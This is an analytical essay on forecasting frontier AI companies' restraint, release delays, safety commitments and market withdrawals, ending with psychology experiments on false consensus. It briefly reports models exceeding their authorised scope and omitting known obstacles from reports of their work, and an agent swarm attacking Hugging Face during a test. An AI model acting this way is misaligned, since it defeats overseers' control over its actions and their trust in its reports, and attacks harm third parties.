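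OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It released the model but kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, Axios reported. OpenAI had suspended much of its work on Astra in August, as the model neared that threshold, which broadly fits the framework's promise to halt. The limited release followed within weeks, though someone might reasonably have expected OpenAI to keep a model at the highest danger level inside the company. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also reached Critical and was the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

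OpenAI restricted only the cyber functions, so security explains the limits better than cost does. Legal requirements may also have contributed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles requirements such as those of the EU AI Act, while its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that can go beyond them. A forecaster should check both documents, because a limit that the law requires will remain even if the company changes its policy.

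The GPT-6.1 Astra case had less to do with a dangerous capability. OpenAI held the model back in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that people had expected it in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model than if GPT-6.1 had appeared in October.

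An ordinary concern for quality would explain this decision almost as well as caution would. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and business customers would complain. The replacement doesn't suggest a very strict standard, either. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had found a similar fault in GPT-6.1. However, the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a clear improvement on the cancelled model.

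In all four cases, the company released the full model, a restricted version or a successor within nine months. When a developer withholds a model, a forecaster should probably expect a later or limited release by default, and require strong evidence to predict that the model will never be released. These are famous cases, though, and nobody outside the companies can count the models they abandoned without announcing them.

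### Grading companies on their commitments

Researchers have tried to measure more systematically whether companies keep their promises. Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments to grade each company on what it had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

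A company that scored zero in this study may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could credit only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. None of the eight commitments was a promise to stop, so forecasters can't use OpenAI's 83% as the probability that it will hold back a dangerous model.

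The commitments that companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 come much closer to restraint. The signatories agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies that twelve companies published afterwards against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the failure to specify the capabilities at which a company would pause development.

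Industries such as aviation and nuclear power set a high standard for a young field. The researchers also graded written policies, not behaviour, and a company could ignore an excellent policy or stop a dangerous project without a written one. For forecasting, the missing thresholds matter more than the totals. If a company hasn't stated when it would pause, nobody can derive a conditional forecast from its policy or later show that it broke its word.

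Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the scaling policy and found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that the risk had been minimal and responded partly by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. These admissions are a good sign of candour, but they concern procedure. The yearly outside review under version 3.0 will also check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it made the right decisions.

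### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was speeding up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

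Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so the essay did not forecast a pause.

Shortly before the essay appeared, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argued that Amodei had repeated Coxon's account of the problem but had not adopted his solution. On this reading, admitting evaluators lets outsiders see what Anthropic does, but any real slowdown depends on others. Companies would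 need an exemption from US antitrust law before they could negotiate limits with one another.

Other executives' replies were easy to make. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted on the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that he later said pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right but proposed no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had recently raised $20 billion to expand. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, but said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

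Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. Altman's and Musk's agreement with Amodei fits that description. Zuckerberg rejected a general slowdown but reported an actual delay, so his company might have shown more restraint than one whose chief executive had merely agreed with Amodei. Coxon gave up a lot by resigning, which makes his resignation stronger evidence of what he believed, but he no longer had any say in what Anthropic did.

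The promise to admit evaluators seems to have been partly kept so far. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agreed that the companies were doing something useful but said they were not giving evaluators the full access that employees have, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. This promise depended least on rivals, so companies will probably fall further short on the others.

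Events between September and the end of November favour the more hopeful reading. OpenAI paused and cancelled a release, and Anthropic delayed its next large training run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, with more than 100 further employees following. Amodei described the delays as costly, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have published the essay without taking these steps.

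The companies would probably have made some of these decisions without any essay. Incidents triggered OpenAI's pauses, and a faulty model led it to cancel the release. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident prompted it and it came after the company's share offering. That timing weakens the suspicion that Amodei was trying to attract investors, although a newly listed company still cares about its share price.

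Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is a rough measure of how much delay it will accept when its competitors don't have to. The law that Amodei proposed would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI, while Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The two rules may not cover the same models. If they do, Anthropic is willing to accept roughly a sixth to a quarter of the proposed delay on its own and wants the law to impose the rest on everyone, which would make its promise more than empty talk but less than a commitment to the full delay regardless of what others do.

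Agreement among the companies still looks distant. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier developers to slow down together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared standards that would limit how far AI could surpass people. Diario TI noted that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal therefore doesn't yet give forecasters a usable condition.

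Anthropic has given itself two dates that outsiders can check. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and its delayed pre-training could begin that month. Publishing the framework on time would require little sacrifice. Anthropic would give up much more by extending the delay while OpenAI continued to train, so an extension would be better evidence that it will hold back even when its rivals do not.

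## The record of threatened and actual withdrawals

No frontier developer appears to have carried out a public threat to leave a country. AI companies have more often launched products late, removed a single product or cut off a group of customers, usually without threatening to do so first.

| Case | Kind of event | Stated reason | What observers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Removal after a regulator's order | Privacy investigation | No published odds known | Back after four weeks |
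| OpenAI and the EU, May 2023 | Threat of full exit | Draft AI Act too strict | EU politicians treated it as pressure | Dropped after two days |
| OpenAI and China, June 2024 | Customer group cut off | China not a supported country | Chinese rivals would gain customers | Block began in July 2024; no reversal known |
| Meta and the EU, July 2024 | Launches withheld | Unpredictable regulation | A showdown with regulators | Meta also withheld Llama 4 in April 2025 |
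| Anthropic and Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Customer group cut off | Legal and security risks | A small loss of revenue | No reversal known |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Dispute with one customer | Limits on military use | 28% chance that the penalty would stick | A judge blocked the penalty |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Removal after a US order | National security | 57–79% chance of return by about 1 July | Back after 19 days |
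| ByteDance and Alibaba, July 2026 | One feature removed | New Chinese rules | No published odds known | Any return unconfirmed |

### OpenAI's two-day threat

In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. He had told Reuters he'd heard that the EU would soften the draft, so he may not have expected OpenAI to have to leave.

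The Decoder (2023) argued that OpenAI had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. This argument came after the reversal, so it isn't a forecast, but anyone could have made it on the first day. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, called the threat blackmail. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* reported that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the internal market, said the rules were not negotiable. Both evidently saw the threat as a negotiating move, though neither gave a probability that OpenAI would leave.

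The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and OpenAI stayed in the EU market. In August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT under the stricter tier of another law, the Digital Services Act, because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of its global revenue under that law. OpenAI said it was preparing to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

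### Late launches in Europe

Companies avoid regulators much more often by launching late than by withdrawing. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, from the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that this would apply to later multimodal models too, and that Apple had made a similar announcement the month before. The Decoder noted that Meta still offered Europeans the text-only version of its largest Llama 3 model.

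Meta kept its word the following April, when it released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. The chatbots in Meta's messaging apps reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Apple had refused to release its AI features in the EU but did so that spring.

CEPA, a policy institute, reported that many European policymakers suspected companies of holding products back to discredit the new rules. The companies said they were being prudent. The best evidence on this dispute is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which compared 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. For Meta alone, the figures were about 26% and 15%.

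The researchers found 68 delays or non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where it covered training on personal data, and it was more of a problem for models that handled images, audio or video than for text models. That pattern fits fairly well with companies acting out of prudence, since a company that only wanted to protest the rules could have withheld text models too. However, the researchers relied on public sources, and companies have a reason to publicly blame regulators for products that are simply late.

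The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, yet companies held back more in the EU. GovAI's study attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify it. A forecaster who read only the statutes would have missed the difference. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but the EU could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models during the study period. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

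Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models under the EU AI Act, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Euronews (2026) predicted that some of the most advanced models might reach the EU a few weeks late. On 29 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, including one set to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

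There is still no confirmed case of a developer withholding a model from the EU because of these powers. GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld there between January and May 2026, so the rate was already low when enforcement began, and it is too early to rule out an effect. A company may also gain less than it expects by withholding a model. Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public.

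### Removals that followed government action

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal information while it investigated a possible data breach. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator said it would lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April, and that the service returned on 28 April. Because the conditions and the deadline were public, forecasters mainly had to judge whether OpenAI could meet the conditions in time.

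The removal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was harder to forecast. In a letter on 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

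The government's order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. A forecaster who correctly predicted the order could still have badly underestimated how many users would lose access.

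On 15 June, Polymarket's price implied a 78.5% chance that Fable would return by 1 July, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). About two days later, traders on Kalshi gave a 57% chance of a return before 1 July and 67% before 10 July. Access returned on 1 July. If the exchanges applied those dates literally, Polymarket's contract would have resolved yes and Kalshi's first contract no, giving Brier scores of about 0.05 and 0.32. Most of that gap comes from the difference between "by" and "before", so it is weak evidence of which traders understood the dispute better.

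Polymarket's price had fallen and partly recovered by 24 June, when Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* showed a 65% chance of a return by 1 July, up 37 points. Traders gave only a 41% chance of a return by 30 June. That price deserves little weight because only $40 had been traded in the 30 June contract, though traders might have expected the government to act exactly on 1 July.

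ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents, which are user-made chatbots with human personalities, as Chinese rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. The withdrawal was partial, since both companies kept their other AI products. The government set the date, but the companies had some choice between changing the feature and dropping it. A published date for a new law is a good warning that a product may disappear, but forecasters can't tell from it whether a company will change the product or drop it.

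### Cutting off a group of customers

In late June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. China had never been on its list of supported countries, so OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule that many developers had been getting around. Chinese AI companies quickly offered to take on the customers who were losing access. The block was only partial, since Microsoft said its Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud.

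In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the company operated. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, at a time when its annualised revenue was about $5 billion. Neither developer made a threat beforehand or asked the Chinese government for a concession, so forecasters who watched only for public threats would have missed both decisions.

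Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the terms of service for a single customer. CFG's *Enforcement Spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label the US government had previously given only to firms linked to hostile foreign governments.

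The penalty could have been far worse than losing a customer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft hold military contracts and supply much of the computing power Anthropic rents, so a ban that broad would have prevented the company from remaining a frontier developer. Anthropic replied that the label restricted only the use of its Claude models on Pentagon contracts.

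Prices recovered within days, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A contract tracking Anthropic's expected value at its share listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion. On Polymarket, the chance that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%, recovering only half of its loss. The blogger nevertheless concluded that the label had had no effect.

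The blogger estimated that government contracts made up about 5% of Anthropic's business and work with military contractors perhaps another 5%. Against that loss, Claude rose from 120th to first in Apple's App Store amid the publicity. Traders gave the label a 28% chance of surviving in court. A federal judge blocked it, though the final result of the litigation is unconfirmed. By June, Kalshi described Anthropic as worth nearly a trillion dollars. The traders were right not to panic, but Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that spring that its valuation can't be used to measure how much the dispute cost it.

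### Giving up frontier models

In June 2023 Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion to build larger models. On 7 March 2024 it released one that it claimed came close to GPT-4. Twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, and most of the staff followed them. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses.

That June, Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which built AI agents. Adept said that continuing to train its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Its public models were small, so it is a weaker example of a frontier developer than Inflection. In August, Google hired back the founders of Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, and Character.AI said it would rely more on other developers' models.

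Nobody seems to have published a probability for any of the three exits. Commentators had often warned that rising costs would force out smaller developers, but they gave no names or dates, so their warnings can't be scored. In the months before the Adept and Character.AI deals, The Information reported that both companies were in talks with larger ones. Those reports were more useful, but by then the decisions were close. None of the three companies threatened to quit. A struggling developer has no government to bargain with, and it may lose staff and investors if it admits doubts about its future.

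The best early signal of a withdrawal was probably a developer's cash compared with the likely cost of its next model. The cost of the largest known training run grew by about 125% a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. At that rate, after two years, a company that started with enough cash for five such runs would have enough for only one, even if it spent nothing in the meantime. The comparison shows when a developer will need a rich partner or new investors, but not whether it will find them.

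### Disputes over news on large platforms

AI developers have threatened to withdraw from markets too few times to give a useful rate. There is a longer record of disputes over whether Google and Meta (called Facebook until late 2021) must pay publishers for news. Like AI developers, these companies could switch off a service in one country and keep it running elsewhere.

| Dispute | What the company said it would do | What the government did | What the company did |
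|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Spain, 2014 | Close Google News | Kept a compulsory fee for publishers | Closed it from December 2014 to June 2022 |
| Google in Australia, 2021 | Withdraw its search engine | Amended its law | Stayed and paid publishers |
| Facebook in Australia, 2021 | Block news | Amended the same law | Blocked news for about a week |
| Meta in Canada, 2023 | Block news | Kept its law | Has blocked news since August 2023 |
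| Google in Canada, 2023 | Remove links to news | Agreed to a fixed payment of C$100 million a year | Stayed and paid |

Together with OpenAI's threat to the EU, that makes six public threats. None ended with the company leaving a country entirely, but in three cases the company carried out the narrower act it had threatened. Google's closure in Spain is a borderline case, because Google announced it five days ahead, after the law had passed. Without it, companies carried out two of five threats, both made by Meta.

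The risk of an exit may be above zero even though none of these six threats led to one. If companies left after 39% of such threats, six in a row would still end without an exit about one time in twenty. The cases are also not independent, since two concern the same Australian law and two the same Canadian law. Only OpenAI threatened to stop operating in a whole region, so most of these companies never threatened the kind of full exit being counted.

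These cases are also well known, because people remember a news blackout that affected millions and soon forget a lobbyist's warning that came to nothing. A complete list would probably show that companies carry out fewer than half of their threats, but outsiders can't compile one because some threats are made in private.

Successful threats distort the rate differently, because they look like bluffs even if the company would have left. In the three disputes where the government changed its terms, Google removed nothing in two, and Facebook's block lasted about a week in the third. In Spain and in Meta's Canadian dispute, the government held firm and the company removed the service for years. OpenAI's case is hard to classify because the EU changed the AI Act repeatedly, and for many reasons, before adopting it.

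A forecast of removal can therefore depend as much on the government as on the company. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a government will keep its bill unchanged, and a 60% chance that the company will then remove the product. She forecasts an 18% chance of removal. If the government announces that it won't negotiate and she believes it, her forecast rises to 60%, although she has learned nothing new about the company.

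### What makes a threat believable

Meta and Google faced the same Canadian law in the same year. Meta blocked news and Google negotiated, as one would expect from what each stood to lose. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it could remove news and lose little advertising. Google had more to lose because a search engine that can't find news is a much worse product.

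The same reasoning explains most of the AI cases. Suppose Northgate earns $200 million a year in profit from a country and a new law would cost it $50 million a year. Leaving would make it $150 million a year worse off than staying, so a threat to leave would be hard to believe. If the law would cost $300 million a year, or if nobody could say what compliance required, the threat would be much more credible. OpenAI stood to lose most of the European market in 2023, whereas Anthropic gave up perhaps a few percent of its revenue under its 2025 rule.

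A company may leave a small market, even when leaving loses it money, to discourage larger countries from passing the same law. Meta had this reason to remove news in Canada, where a settlement could have set a price for news elsewhere. A company may also give up revenue because of its values, as Anthropic apparently did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A forecaster who looks only at profit in one country will underestimate the chance of withdrawal in such cases.

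Companies are more likely to withdraw a service briefly, and less likely to withdraw it permanently, when they can easily restore it. Facebook restored news in Australia within days of getting its concessions, and OpenAI could switch ChatGPT back on in Italy as soon as the regulator agreed. Inflection's exit would have been harder to reverse because most of its researchers had gone to Microsoft.

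When a government orders a removal, the developer's revenue matters much less, because the developer can't choose to stay. Italy and the United States both ended their restrictions within a month, but two cases are weak evidence that the next one will be short. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the American settlement a fragile truce. GovAI's researchers thought that US national security concerns might now limit European access to frontier models more than European regulation does. If they are right, forecasters who study only the EU's rules and developers' threats will miss the larger constraint on European access.

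## Experiments on predicting others from oneself

Forecasts of spending, pauses and withdrawals rarely show whether the forecaster was projecting, because analysts and traders don't publish what they would do in the company's place. Psychologists can ask people both what they would do and what they expect others to do. Their experiments, mostly on students, show that people predict others partly from themselves, though this is often reasonable when they know little else.

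### The sandwich-board request

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent" and to count the people who commented on it. Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student privately agreed or refused, then estimated what percentage of others would agree. The average estimate was 62.2% among the 48 who agreed and 33.0% among the 32 who refused.

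Another 104 students only read about the request and said what they would do. Their estimates were about as far apart.

| Request | Students | Share who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, both signs | 104 | 52% | 61.4% | 30.4% | 31.0 |
| Real, "Eat at Joe's" | 40 | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 |
| Real, "Repent" | 40 | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 |
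| Real, both signs | 80 | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 |

The false consensus effect is the gap between the two groups' estimates. It doesn't require anyone to overestimate how common their own choice is. Students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign underestimated how many others would, guessing 60.8% when the figure was 70%. A gap means that at least one group was wrong, but it doesn't show which. For both real signs, the students who refused made less accurate estimates.

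Ross and colleagues also gave 320 students one of four short stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use a filmed comment in an advertisement. Students who chose an option estimated that it was more common than students who rejected it did, by about 17 percentage points on average. In another study, 80 students described themselves on 34 usable items and estimated how many college students were like them. On 32 items, students who fit a description estimated that it was more common than other students did, but the difference was not statistically reliable for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

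Some of the largest gaps concerned political predictions. Students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within a decade thought 63.3% of students shared that view, while those who didn't expect it put the figure at 34.6%. This suggests that a forecaster may mistake her own expectation for the common view. It doesn't show that the forecasts themselves were biased, because the students were estimating how many people held a view, not how likely the event was.

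The students' own choices also affected how they judged individuals. Those who had refused to wear the sign drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about that of someone who refused. Similarly, an analyst who would never pause a profitable project might attribute a rival's pause to its managers' character, and so fail to raise her estimate of how likely other companies are to pause.

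A 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate false consensus effect, according to Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári in *False Consensus Effect*. The size of the effect depended on the procedure, including how many choices people made and whether they estimated others' choices before or after making their own. Klein and colleagues (2018) found the effect again in *Many Labs 2*, a large project that reran well-known psychology experiments in many places.

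There are several possible causes. People may want to believe that their choices are sensible, or may find it easier to imagine the option they chose. They also tend to spend time with people like themselves, so even an accurate count of the people they know would give a biased estimate. An analyst who talks mostly to other cautious investors could overestimate how common caution is without projecting her own onto anyone.

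### Why some projection is reasonable

Stephen Hoch (1987) and Robyn Dawes (1989) argued that a person's own choice is evidence about other people. Most people belong to the majority on most questions, so someone who assumes that others share her views will be right more often than not. Dawes (1999) added that researchers overlook this when they call every such inference a false consensus effect. Any one person is more likely to make a common choice than a rare one, so one person's choice is some evidence of which choices are common.

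A small calculation shows how much it tells us. Let *p* be the share of students who would wear the sign, and suppose a student called Dana has no idea what it is. She treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so her expected share is 1/2. She then finds that she would agree to wear it. This would be four times as likely if the true share were 80% as it would be if the share were 20%, so she should give the higher share four times as much weight. In general, she weights each value in proportion to *p*, and her new expected share is

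∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

A student who starts with the same beliefs but refuses should weight each value by 1 − *p*, which gives 1/3. Two rational students' estimates could therefore differ by 33 points. In the real sandwich-board study, the gap was 29 points. By this standard, the students projected slightly too little on average, though those asked to wear the "Repent" sign projected too much.

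This defence weakens as Dana learns what other people chose. The expected share who agree is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if *k* of *n* randomly chosen people have agreed and every share was equally likely at the start. If Dana has already seen ten people agree and ten refuse, her own agreement should move her estimate only from 50% to 12/23, or about 52%. She is giving her own choice far too much weight if she still says 67%.

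The calculation also treats Dana as a random member of the group she is predicting. In the earlier example, the analyst's small data-centre firm could not get a loan. That firm was not a random member of the group of companies that build the largest data centres, so its trouble was weaker evidence about a rich rival than Dana's choice is about other students.

### Weighing oneself more than another known person

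If people projected only because they lacked other evidence, they would weigh someone else's answer as heavily as their own. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) tested this with 97 students at Brown University. Each student agreed or disagreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would agree. A computer then showed each student an answer described as coming from a randomly chosen earlier participant, and the student estimated again.

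In the final estimates, a student's own answer made a difference of 21.2 points, while the other person's made a difference of 9.5. The gap is clearest among students who saw an answer opposite to their own. Those who agreed while the other person disagreed estimated 58.9%, and those in the reverse position estimated 47.2%. The two groups' estimates should have been about the same, because both had one agreement and one disagreement to go on.

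Some of this difference may have been reasonable. The students could be certain of their own answers but may have doubted the computer's claim. In fact, the experimenters had decided in advance which answer each student would see. People also know how strongly they hold a view and why, which could help them judge how common it is.

Another of Krueger and Clement's experiments is harder to explain that way. They had 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimate how many people agreed to wear the sign, then asked them to imagine meeting one, three and finally 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. Twenty agreements should raise the estimate to about 95%, and one more person's choice should then change it by less than 5 points. But after the 20 agreements, students who would have worn the sign estimated 66.7%, and those who would have refused estimated 51.8%. The gap of about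 15 points was not significantly smaller than at the start.

Another 97 students did a similar task with coloured chips drawn from an urn. After imagining that one blue chip had been drawn, three-quarters of them estimated that half the chips were blue, though the correct estimate was two-thirds. This suggests that the students in the original sandwich-board study probably did not reach a reasonable average through careful statistical reasoning. People tend to give a single observation too little weight unless it is about themselves.

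Warning people about the bias did not help much. Krueger and Clement asked another 122 students to estimate how many adults would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves, such as "I like poetry". Some students read a warning, some saw the correct figure after every estimate, and some got both. Seeing the correct figures reduced the average error from about 22 points to 18 or 19, but neither the figures nor the warning reduced the students' tendency to project their own answers onto others.

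The same experiment supports part of Hoch's argument. The students' estimates were slightly related to the true figures, but this relationship vanished when the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. Without projection, the students would have done no better than chance at judging which statements were more popular. However, students with unusual views projected as much as typical ones, so projection helped the typical students but misled the others. A forecaster who reasons from her own firm therefore needs to ask how typical it is.

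### What cooperators and competitors expect

Predictions of restraint also depend on whether the other side will cooperate. In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, Kelley and Stahelski (1970) concluded, drawing on earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, that competitive players expect nearly everyone to compete, while cooperative players expect a mix of both. Competing in the game corresponds to pressing on, and cooperating to holding back.

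They explained the difference by what happens when the game is repeated. Suppose a player meets ten others, of whom five want to compete and five will cooperate as long as their partner does. A cooperative player sees five compete and five cooperate, but a competitive player soon sees all ten compete, because the five cooperators start defending themselves. The competitive player has correctly observed what people did, but has missed that half of them would have cooperated with a cooperative partner.

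This differs from simple projection because the competitive player is drawing on real experience, though that player's own conduct partly produced it. A developer that always presses on may likewise find that its rivals do the same. In the earlier example, a company would hold back only if it thought its rival had more than a 60% chance of doing so. Managers with this experience could keep their estimate below 60% indefinitely.

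The evidence for two stable types of player is mixed. *Role enactment versus typology* (Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart, 1981) reported that previous tests had left some doubt about whether the idea was valid. In a later experiment, people showed the predicted pattern when they judged the general population but not when they judged a specific group. People of every type also expected their own type to be more common than people of other types did, which is consistent with the false consensus effect.

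These results suggest that people who would not pause AI development themselves will give low probabilities to a voluntary pause, and that their forecasts will vary less between companies than other people's. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters what they would do if they ran each company. A low forecast alone doesn't show that someone is predicting from what they would do, because a cooperative person who has studied the companies' incentives could give the same number.

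The game is much less useful for predicting what the companies themselves will do. A player decides alone within seconds, whereas a developer's executives have to consider investors, contracts, staff and the law. They can also talk to rivals in public and announce their reasons. In the ordinary game, the only reason to hold back is to cooperate, but a developer may also pause because of a safety incident, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

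### Entering a market without considering who else will enter

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied a different mistake about rivals in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, groups of 12 to 16 players decided at the same time, without talking, whether to enter an imaginary market. The experimenters announced whether two, four, six or eight entrants could make money that round. Entrants who ranked high enough shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out earned nothing.

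If the market had room for four and nine people entered, the four winners gained $50 between them and the five losers lost $10 each, so the group broke even. Each entrant beyond the market's capacity cost the group $10, so with 11 entrants the group lost $20. Players who thought they would rank in the top four still had a reason to enter.

In some rounds the ranks were random, and in others they depended on how well players did in a later test of skill, such as a trivia quiz. More people entered when skill mattered. The increase was greatest among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their earnings. In their skill rounds, the entrants as a group lost money on average. Many entrants expected the group to lose money but thought they would make a profit themselves, so they had not simply underestimated how many others would enter.

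The two researchers called this mistake reference group neglect. Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that the volunteers seemed to overlook that the other players had also volunteered and thought they were skilled. A good trivia player may beat most of the public but be only average among people who signed up for a trivia contest. Other experiments support a different explanation for excess entry, that people like uncertain bets on subjects they feel they understand, even if they don't overrate their own skill.

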